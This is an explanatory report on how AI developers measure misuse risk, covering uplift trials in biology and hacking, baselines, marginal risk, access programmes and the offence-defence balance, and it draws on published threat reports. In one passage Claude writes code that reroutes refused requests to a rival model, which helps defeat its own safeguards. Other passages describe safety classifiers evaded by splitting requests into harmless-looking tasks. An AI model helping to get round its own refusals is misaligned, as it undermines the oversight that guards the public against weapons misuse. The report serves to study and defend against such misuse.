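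Gupta and colleagues also required stronger evidence for each effect, because researchers who make many comparisons will find some apparent effects by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real dangers. In most research, a false alarm is the error to avoid, but here it is worse to miss a model that makes a catastrophe possible. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They also want anyone who claims that a model is safe to show that its effect lies within limits chosen beforehand, because failing to find a significant difference proves little.

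Vaccaro and colleagues seem right about decisions to release a model, where one of the two errors does much more harm than the other. But Gupta and colleagues' practice of setting the criteria first is worth keeping, since a company that sees the results first can easily find a reason to dismiss them.

### Trials of practical work

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no sign of uplift. Everyone, including those without Claude, did surprisingly well at the basic tasks. Anthropic then helped sponsor a much larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025.

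*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a study of 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it.

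The main measure was whether a participant finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions. On average, they had expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it to finish.

The result doesn't show that AI was useless, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result was known, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it makes a very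 large average effect unlikely.

Other results suggested that AI helped modestly. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but rarely to finish them.

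Practical trials of hacking are easier to arrange, since people can attack practice systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned one from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, and most uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

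RAND published these findings in May 2026, but newer models had already made them out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude do tasks on a computer by itself. Using models available in April, it solved each challenge in less than an hour, and all of them for under $20 in total. The person running it needed no knowledge of hacking and mostly restarted stalled processes. The earlier volunteers had used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its advice and act on it. When the model does the work itself, the user's skill matters much less, so a trial of people with chatbots will underestimate the danger.

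Laboratory trials go out of date for the same reason. Companies released four new frontier models during Active Site's trial, according to METR (2026), a post by someone who worked on the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The post proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. Some models would then be on sale for months before anyone had tested them in a laboratory. That might be acceptable if the developer can tighten safeguards later, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall it.

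Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a cheaper supplement, which is to use past trials to work out how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then estimate each new model's uplift from its scores alone. This might work for small improvements to a chatbot, but it would probably have failed in RAND's case, where part of the change was in how people used the models.

### Why the results disagree

A written plan mostly tests knowledge, and language models have plenty of it. Laboratory work also needs *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by watching and doing, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample free of contamination. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

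Novices also find it hard to notice when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes an expert might have caught. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Benchmarks have a similar bias because experts write the questions, in precise terms a beginner wouldn't know to use.

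Small gains can add up when a task has many steps, but one difficult step can cancel them. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, which gives about a 3% chance of completing all five. If a model raises the chance at every step to 60%, the overall chance rises to almost 8%, which is 2.5 times as high. But if the model helps with only four steps and the fifth has a 1% chance of success, the overall chance can't exceed 1%, however good the plan is. Graders can easily miss such a step in a written plan, because it may take only one line to describe.

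The trials also differ in whether the models could refuse. Anthropic and Active Site removed safeguards to see how much help a model could give. In RAND's hacking trial, half the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to try again three or more times. RAND therefore measured the uplift from a model together with its safeguards. Both measurements are useful, but only the one without safeguards is a reasonable guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

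### Volunteers and determined attackers

The people in these trials were mostly students or paid recruits who meant no harm. Some of the differences between them and real attackers make the results too reassuring. Active Site's volunteers could not study at home, ask anyone for advice or continue after eight weeks, but a determined attacker could do all three. People with AI had got further than those without it by the end, so more time might have widened the gap. Volunteers may also make poor use of the models. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. In Active Site's laboratory, 40% of people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. It isn't clear that doing so would have helped, since heavier users of AI were no more successful at cell culture.

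Other differences work in the opposite direction. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Its volunteers did each task separately and didn't have to combine them into one continuous project. Nobody in Amazon's trial tried to carry out a plan, so the experts' estimates of success were informed guesses.

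Trials can also miss rare effects, because they estimate the effect on a typical recruit, while the danger may come from a few exceptional people. If a model makes one person in 100 capable of an attack and doesn't help the other 99, the average will barely change. Detecting that effect would take a far larger trial, and the kind of person who would spend a year working on an attack may not sign up for a paid trial.

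The trials also provide more evidence about novices than about experts. METR notes in its post that teams of experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Anthropic took a first step toward testing experts by asking ten biologists with doctorates to plan a biological catastrophe with help from Mythos Preview. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. But Anthropic describes no group working without the model on this task, so the size of the improvement was the graders' impression.

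### Choosing the baseline

In most of these trials, the control group had internet access but no AI. These trials measured how much AI adds to internet access, but not how much a new model adds to the AI people already have. The Mythos Preview trial allowed both comparisons.

The information a control group has can matter as much as its tools. On one of Zhang and colleagues' eight tests, people with AI scored 53%, slightly below the 58% scored by people without it. This is probably because the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on. Finding that paper would otherwise have been a large part of the work, and AI might well have helped with it.

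The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed with the tools of some starting year, and each new model multiplies the previous model's success rate by 1.2.

| Release | Success rate | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the starting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 5.0% | – | – |
| First | 6.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 7.2% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
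| Third | 8.6% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Fourth | 10.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 12.4% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Sixth | 14.9% | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Suppose each new model raises attackers' success rate 1.2-fold, and a company has promised to act when a model doubles that rate. The company would act at the fourth release if it kept the original baseline, but it would never act if it compared each model only with the one before. By the sixth release, attackers would be succeeding about three times as often, even though each comparison was accurate. No trial of ordinary size could detect a single 1.2-fold step.

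A fixed baseline prevents this drift. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, so models released since then can't raise it. But the policy gives 2023 only as an example in a footnote, and Anthropic could choose another year without changing the threshold.

A fixed baseline, such as 2023, is also hard to reproduce. A control group in 2026 can work without AI, but it will still find newer papers, videos and web pages, some of them written by AI. An old baseline also becomes less useful for deciding what to do about one model. If ten other models already give the same help, a comparison with 2023 will show a large uplift, but withholding the eleventh will do little to protect anyone. Developers need a fixed baseline to measure how far AI as a whole has changed the danger, and a current one to measure what a particular release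 would change. A company that reports only the current comparison leaves out the accumulated risk.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for a current baseline in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They thought that people often blamed open models, whose weights anyone can download, for dangers that existed anyway. In their six-step framework, an analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

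An open model that writes convincing phishing emails might add little risk if criminals can already get such emails from a closed model and spam filters stop most of them. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that it was not yet good enough to show how much risk open models added. Their framework is broader than an uplift trial because it accounts for defences. Its weakness is that the baseline includes closed models, and so rises whenever a company releases a better one.

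### Comparing a developer with its rivals

Kapoor and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that open models add. Anthropic's policy uses a similar term, *marginal risk analysis*, more narrowly, for an argument that the company's own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. An uplift trial might show that attackers are three times as likely to succeed with a model as with a search engine. In a marginal risk analysis, the company could accept that result and still argue that releasing the model adds little risk, because a rival already sells one that is just as helpful.

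Anthropic allows itself to use the marginal risk argument under certain conditions. If it decides that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it uses this argument as part of its justification for going ahead, its risk report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its judgement, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, whereas normally approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy is enough. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution is small.

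OpenAI's 2025 framework covers a similar situation. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in an area of risk, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

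Competitors' precautions can also oblige Anthropic to strengthen its own. If all its leading competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their precautions and delaying its own models until it does. But this applies only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so it might not apply to a model whose main danger is weapons misuse. More generally, if any competitor finds a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay its models.

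The most serious problem with marginal risk analysis is that every developer can use it at once. Suppose 2% of attempts at some attack succeed without AI, and 6% succeed with any one of five equally capable models, each from a different developer. Together the developers have tripled the success rate, but each can truthfully say that its own marginal contribution is zero, because attackers would switch to another model if it withdrew its own.

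A developer can reply that this is why it shouldn't have to withdraw alone, since it would lose customers and influence without taking anything away from attackers. This argument was much of Anthropic's case for giving up its promise to pause. It is sound if the other four companies would behave the same either way, but each release puts pressure on rivals to release something as good. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage, since two companies with the same rule couldn't keep lowering their safeguards below each other's. But both could still end up only slightly more careful than the least careful company in the industry.

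The argument also assumes that one model can replace another. Attackers may do better with several. The hacker in the Amazon case used at least two services and seems to have done better as a result. A second model can check the first one's answers or help when the first refuses. Where models work better together, withdrawing one would reduce the risk even if the others were equally capable.

A company can test a competitor's public model, but it can't easily see how the competitor monitors its use or what the competitor's unreleased models can do. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. For the same reason, a company should be cautious about claiming that a rival's model is just as dangerous as its own.

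Still, ignoring rivals altogether would be a mistake, because safeguards can also do harm. A filter that blocks questions about hacking, for example, also blocks people trying to protect their own systems. If attackers can easily get the same answers elsewhere, the filter may do more harm than good. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to which safeguards are worth having, but it is a much weaker reason for calling a danger acceptable, especially when the company making the argument also wants to release the model.

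## What happens to the attacker's identity and intent

Defence analysts have long held that a threat needs both capability and intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the rule to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as a formula:

*Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent*

If either capability or intent falls to zero, the threat disappears. A neighbour with a large army but no wish to use it poses no threat, and neither does an enemy with no weapons. Singer hoped to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough notes that the Cold War threat ended instead because hostile intent disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed. Both terms are estimates, so their product is the threat a government perceives, which may be far from the real one.

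In the four-factor identity, intent mostly determines the share of potential attackers who make an attempt. Capability thresholds replace that share with an assumption that somebody will try. They specify the threat actor's level of skill, and sometimes a budget, but not what the actor wants. In Singer's terms, this fixes intent at its maximum.

### Reasons to assume a willing attacker

Intent is hard to observe, even for governments with agencies devoted to the task. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo suggests that history might have gone differently if British leaders had grasped the extent of Nazi Germany's aims in the 1930s. The British were studying one country with a very public leader, while an AI developer has millions of users and may know little about most of them beyond an email address and a payment card. A user's aims can also change after the company has checked them.

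One willing person may be enough to carry out the worst attacks. Suppose that each person able to carry out some attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying it in a given year, and that they decide independently. If 1,000 people are able, the chance that at least one tries is about 1%. If 100,000 are able, the chance is 63%, and with a million, an attempt is nearly certain. A model that lets ordinary science graduates do the work of specialists could raise the number of able people from 1,000 to a million. It is then reasonable to assume that somebody will try, without knowing who.

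Leaving out intent makes less sense for the well-resourced groups at the higher thresholds than for novices. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns teams with millions of dollars and highly trained staff. If there are 100 such teams in the world and the same rate applies, the chance of an attempt is only 0.1% a year. The true rate could be much higher for a state weapons programme, so an assessor would need to find it out. This is easier than it is for novices, because an intelligence agency can study 100 teams but not a million graduates.

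Critics of the assumption can make three further points. Far more people are able to do serious harm than attempt it, so a list of what is possible is a poor guide to what will happen. Attackers with equal skill but different motives, such as a spy and a blackmailer, will do different things inside the same network. And many attackers prefer simple, familiar tools, so a model's most advanced capabilities may have little to do with how people misuse it. Records of actual misuse give some evidence on all three points.

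### Reported misuse from 2023 to 2026

Researchers at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google made an early attempt to replace speculation about misuse with evidence from reported cases. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases that news outlets, blogs and social media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They sorted the tactics into those that exploit what a model can do, such as imitating a voice, and those that attack the model itself. Where they could, they also recorded the actor, the target and the goal. The table counts tactics, and a single case could involve several.

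| Goal | Tactics recorded | Most common tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | 66 | Impersonating a real person (20) |
| Making money from products and services | 51 | Producing or spreading content in bulk (14) |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | Impersonating a real person (22) |
| Harassment | 16 | Sexual images made without consent (8) |
| Terrorism and extremism | 4 | Running fake online personas (3) |
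| Cyberattacks | 3 | Producing or spreading content in bulk (2) |

Most cases needed little technical skill. Nearly nine in ten exploited a model's ordinary abilities, and Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world attacks on AI systems themselves. One was a tool to stop companies from copying artists' work, and the other was a chatbot without content restrictions. The other attacks on AI systems were research demonstrations.

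The figures support the claim that motives shape methods. People who wanted to manipulate opinion falsified evidence 14 times, while fraudsters did so once. But impersonation served many purposes, including parody four times. A test of how well a model clones voices doesn't measure intent, so it would give the same score for a comedian's sketch and for a theft like the one in which criminals tricked a finance worker into sending them $25 million by imitating several colleagues on a video call. Even with the whole story of each case, Marchal and colleagues described their judgement of the actor's goal as an educated guess.

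Cyberattacks and terrorism together made up less than 3% of the total, although developers' thresholds deal with attacks of that kind. Such misuse may have been rare, or journalists may seldom have heard about it. The data also come from a time when models could do far less, so they are no guide to the present.

AI companies have since published their own records of accounts they have banned. In October 2025, OpenAI still saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that people in the cases it describes mostly added AI to their existing ways of working.

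Google's reports show how quickly this changed for hacking. In February 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), described productivity gains in late 2025. By May, GTIG was describing industrial-scale use of AI. That spring it also identified the first criminals to use a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop (Larsen, 2026, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*). In September, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with modest resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). In November, GTIG found more attackers using teams of AI agents that work largely by themselves.

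Even so, attackers still prefer simple methods. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, a news story for The Hill, reports that Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said the autonomous attacks mostly exploit unfixed flaws, only much faster and on a larger scale. This preference is less reassuring than it was in 2024, because AI can make an old method far more productive.

Propagandists still rely heavily on methods that need no AI. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a supposed community of experts in Israel that Russian accounts promoted. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the community's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. ChatGPT had not written the site's content. In October, OpenAI exposed a fake research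 centre in Latin America whose Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. But according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of the centre's published work was original research by local staff, who apparently did not know who employed them. A test of how well ChatGPT writes propaganda would show little about either operation.

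OpenAI organises these reports differently from its Preparedness Framework. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) sorts cases by type of operation, such as romance scams and covert influence. The October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, begins each case with the actor and ends with the impact. The teams that investigate users thus still use the actor-and-attack framing, even in companies that adopted thresholds.

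### Anthropic's report of September 2026

The most detailed of these records is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Harm area | One of the actors | What the actor did |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A French-speaking hacktivist | Stole data on people's political opinions |
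| Influence operations | State propaganda institutions | Spread propaganda |
| Surveillance | A consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service | Built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| Scams and fraud | An app studio based in China | Ran more than 20 dating apps in which AI personas posed as people |
| Biological misuse | Scientists whom Anthropic does not name | Planned or wrote up research that could also help make weapons |
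| Conventional weapons | A group in northern Yemen | Developed guidance software for rockets and missiles |
| Distillation | Chinese AI companies | Covertly collected Claude's answers to train their own models |

Within most areas, Anthropic arranges the cases by actor. Each actor has a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The first digit seems to reflect origin, with 1 for actors based in China, 2 for Russia and 3 for Iran, while several codes for criminals and hacktivists start with 5. For each case, Anthropic tries to establish who the actor was, what they wanted and how much Claude helped.

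Two of the hacking cases would count the same under a threshold for hacking ability, even though the attackers' motives led them to act differently. A Russian espionage group wanted to remain unnoticed, so it used AI to check whether security products had detected its tools and to rebuild any that were detected. Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters group sometimes went from first access to mass theft within hours, then tried to frighten their victims by threatening to publish what they had taken.

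Anthropic also concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it, because a lone hacktivist and a state service can run similar campaigns. Its earlier study of 832 banned accounts similarly found that how well actors orchestrate AI systems now separates high-risk from low-risk ones, and technical skill no longer does. This partly confirms the worry behind thresholds for novices, but it also means that thresholds describe attackers by skill just as skill is becoming less informative.

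Older categories of attacker also fit these cases poorly. OpenAI's 2019 tiers reserved the top tier for expert, well-funded groups, yet a Chinese-speaking team that targeted about 50 organisations worldwide included two undergraduates. Anthropic judged that a team in Russia designing an armed drone swarm was made up of freelancers. Eight of the team's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

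Users' records can reveal intent, which no test of the model could do. A Russian procurement manager had Claude draft briefings that openly described a plan to get around European trade controls. A researcher in China who was building software to plan attacks on air defences changed the default scenario to targets in Taiwan. But investigators usually find such evidence only by looking at many conversations together. The procurement manager's individual requests were mundane, such as asking suppliers for prices. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian actor's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less consistently once the actor split the work into smaller, harmless-looking tasks.

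### Five cases in biology

Anthropic gives the biological cases numbers instead of actor codes and withholds the names of the people, institutions and countries. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. It says naming them could put them in danger. Uncertainty about their aims was another reason for withholding the names, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

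The first case began in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can also help scientists develop vaccines. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

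Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location and reached Claude through a service that kept no record of conversations. Its developer had also set it up to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for a better version of this rerouting, because the operator presented the work as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results. The researchers now used safer-sounding language, describing their changes to the virus mostly as losses of function.

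In another case from May, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. This kind of bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread easily between people. Knowing how it might start to do so could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also help someone create one. The researcher seemed to belong to a credible institution but used a privacy-focused email service and disguised their location. Anthropic's classifiers limited the work to two of its weakest models. The company judges that these models gave limited and mostly clerical help, such as analysing data and planning studies.

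The third case concerned orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system. Because of this aim, the classifiers didn't block the request, but knowing what such a gene does is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen it. The user had reached Claude through a reseller whose single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

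The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new ones, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. The catalogue also included components that can paralyse, and the project was part of a state-supported programme. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. This researcher also used Claude to write progress reports, and asked it to keep the identity of some substances vague. In both cases, the classifier let most of the work through.

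### What the cases mean for thresholds and tests

None of these users was a novice. Anthropic built its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, so it was working as intended when it let the toxin research through. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers expert teams, but the test is whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Claude's help in these cases was more ordinary, consisting of drafting, editing, analysis and planning for people who could probably have done the work more slowly without it. An expert programme could gain a good deal from such help over several years without the model reaching either threshold.

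Better capability tests wouldn't settle what the scientists were doing. A tester could grade the orthopoxvirus application for quality, but the grade would be the same whether the work was meant to produce a vaccine or a weapon. The users' intentions might not settle it either. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons while most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. In such cases the intent belongs to the institution, and a conversation with one scientist may show no sign of it.

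Openly stated malice is a poor guide too, because it usually comes from fairly unsophisticated people. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone the way a comic-book villain would, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Engadget described the five cases as uses of Claude to develop biological weapons, but Anthropic wrote only that the work could support such development and that the cases don't show an imminent threat.

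The secrecy suggests bad intent, but some of it has an innocent explanation. Anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to disguise their location to use Claude for any purpose. Hiding the subject of the research, as in the vague progress reports, is better evidence of bad intent, though a scientist might also do it to protect unpublished work or to obey an employer's secrecy rules. Anthropic could establish that the toxin researchers had broken its rules about location, but not that they were planning harm, so it banned them for the location violation.

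### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. They come only from people it caught, so the report leaves out careful attackers who never aroused suspicion and those who downloaded an open model and ran it privately. Anthropic's search for worrying biology covered only 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search would have missed similar work in friendly countries.

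A rise in reported cases can also mean that a company has become better at finding them, so these reports can show that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is. They can't establish what share of potential attackers make an attempt, although they are among the few sources with any information about it.

Outsiders can rarely check the details. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the mass media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of its conclusions, especially about distillation, where the alleged wrongdoers are its competitors. But it also published unflattering facts, such as that the platform operator returned within days and that Claude helped with the code for avoiding its own refusals. Press reports have a different bias. Marchal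 and colleagues acknowledge that fake images of famous people may attract more attention than other misuse.

### How identity returns through access rules

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier can't both allow beneficial research and prevent harm without a reliable way to tell what a user intends. Although Anthropic began by asking what its model could do, it now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to consider who is using them, through programmes for trusted users. These would rely on information about the account and the institution, and on keeping enough data to detect misuse.

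Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, differ in who may use which abilities. When Anthropic introduced them in November 2026, it explained that they are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Because their capabilities are identical, a threshold based only on the model would not distinguish between them.

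OpenAI has done something similar for hacking. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of their teams. Approved users then get fewer refusals when they do security work. This eases a problem OpenAI described in 2025, that many requests could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. For example, someone repairing a program and someone attacking it can start with the same question. Such programmes can also give defenders a head start.

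A verified identity is only indirect evidence of intent. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a powerful model and ten of them mean harm. A check that rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones would let one malicious person through and turn away about 5,000 honest people. That trade-off may be acceptable if one attacker could cause a catastrophe and rejected applicants can still use a restricted version. It is worse for independent researchers, students and small charities, who often have legitimate reasons to apply but no well-known employer to vouch for them.

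A check also fails if someone can use another person's identity. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Stolen keys give an attacker free computing power and make the activity look like the customer's. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach the model failed.

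Only one of the misuse cases in the report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That is encouraging, but people had less time to misuse these models, since Anthropic announced the first Mythos model only in April 2026. Restricted access also protects a capability only while it is hard to get elsewhere. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that capable AI systems may increasingly be able to imitate restricted biological tools using published research and open software. Such systems might also help users restore abilities that a tool's makers deliberately removed.

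### Who is still missing

Access rules work best against outsiders who need a particular company's model, and states often don't need one. The surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service runs on local computers with local models, so it kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant who had designed it with Claude's help. States can also give their scientists genuine passports, university posts and letters of support. A friendly government may not have to hide, since it can pass an identity check as a legitimate customer and still use AI to watch its own citizens.

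Insiders are another gap. A developer that approves a laboratory usually relies on it to choose and supervise its staff, so a dishonest employee there is trusted too. Honest employees can also be a risk. The researchers at the false centre in Latin America, for example, were real people doing real research, and they would have passed almost any check. At AI companies, some staff can use versions of models without safeguards, such as those in the uplift trials. Threat reports based on customers' accounts would not necessarily reveal misuse by these employees.

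Developers are the hardest potential attackers to account for. A company may have sole use of its strongest model for months before release, and its leaders don't have to apply for access. They could use it to gain an unfair advantage over competitors, influence politics or spy on critics. Yet the teams that investigate misuse work for these companies and look mainly for customers who break the rules. If a chief executive misused the model, it would probably come to light only through an employee who spoke up, an outside auditor with access to internal records, or a government investigation.

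## How defenders change the effect of a capability

Access rules are meant to keep a capability away from attackers. Potential targets can also make themselves harder to attack, for example by fixing flawed software or filtering email. In the four-factor identity, this defender adaptation lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, while recovery after an attack lowers the damage.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues tried to predict how the balance between attackers and defenders would settle five or more years later, when both sides would use AI widely but still need people. That period is roughly the present.

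### The forecast of 2018

Brundage and colleagues based their forecast partly on who would have the technology. They expected attackers to become much more harmful if researchers kept publishing their best work openly. They also expected developers and regulators to impose more limits on access. They doubted that limits on sharing code could work alone, because some people would ignore them and well-funded groups could steal what they wanted. But limits could reduce the risk from less capable attackers if combined with more secure systems and careful disclosure.

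Defenders would benefit from AI too, since a spam filter is as easy to copy as a program that writes spam. But some defences, such as drones that catch other drones, might work well and still be too expensive to deploy widely. Police might find it cheaper to use AI to stop attacks at an early stage, though that would not protect anyone from an authoritarian government.

The forecast is most useful on how defences spread. Governments and large companies have the most to lose and can act quickly, so Brundage and colleagues thought that the most destructive attacks would also be the least likely. Most potential victims are in a weaker position. Small firms, individuals, poorer states and companies that are slow to adopt new technology need protection that is cheap or already part of the products they use. This protection would probably come from large technology companies, which would gain even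 more power as a result, or from nonprofits such as Mozilla.

Defences also spread more easily if they are general. A single method of detecting forgeries would be more useful than separate ones for photographs, video and audio. If every attack needs its own defence, building them takes longer and somebody has to pay for each one.

Brundage and colleagues concluded that defenders would probably prevail where a solution was visible, needed little new coordination and suited the incentives of the people who had to adopt it. One of their examples was software companies using AI to find flaws in their own products before attackers did. They were more pessimistic about protecting people from manipulation, and they expected any balance between attackers and defenders to be short-lived.

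### When both sides invest more

The balance can also depend on how much each side invests. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. It uses contest success functions, which calculate the attacker's chance of winning from the two sides' investments. In both cases, extra investment by both sides favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest this may help explain the effects of AI that mainly scales up what people can already do.

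A much simpler model than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use any flaw they find unless defenders have found and repaired it.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
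| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

When attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of the flaws, and defenders repair a share *r* of what they find, the share that attackers can use is *p × (1 − r × p)*. If defenders repair everything they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws. Further improvement helps defenders, who eventually leave almost nothing to exploit. The share that attackers can use starts to fall before *p* reaches 100% only if defenders repair more than half of what they find.

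The searches are independent in the model, but two people using similar AI tools may well find the same flaws. That helps defenders who search first, because they remove the flaws that attackers would have found.

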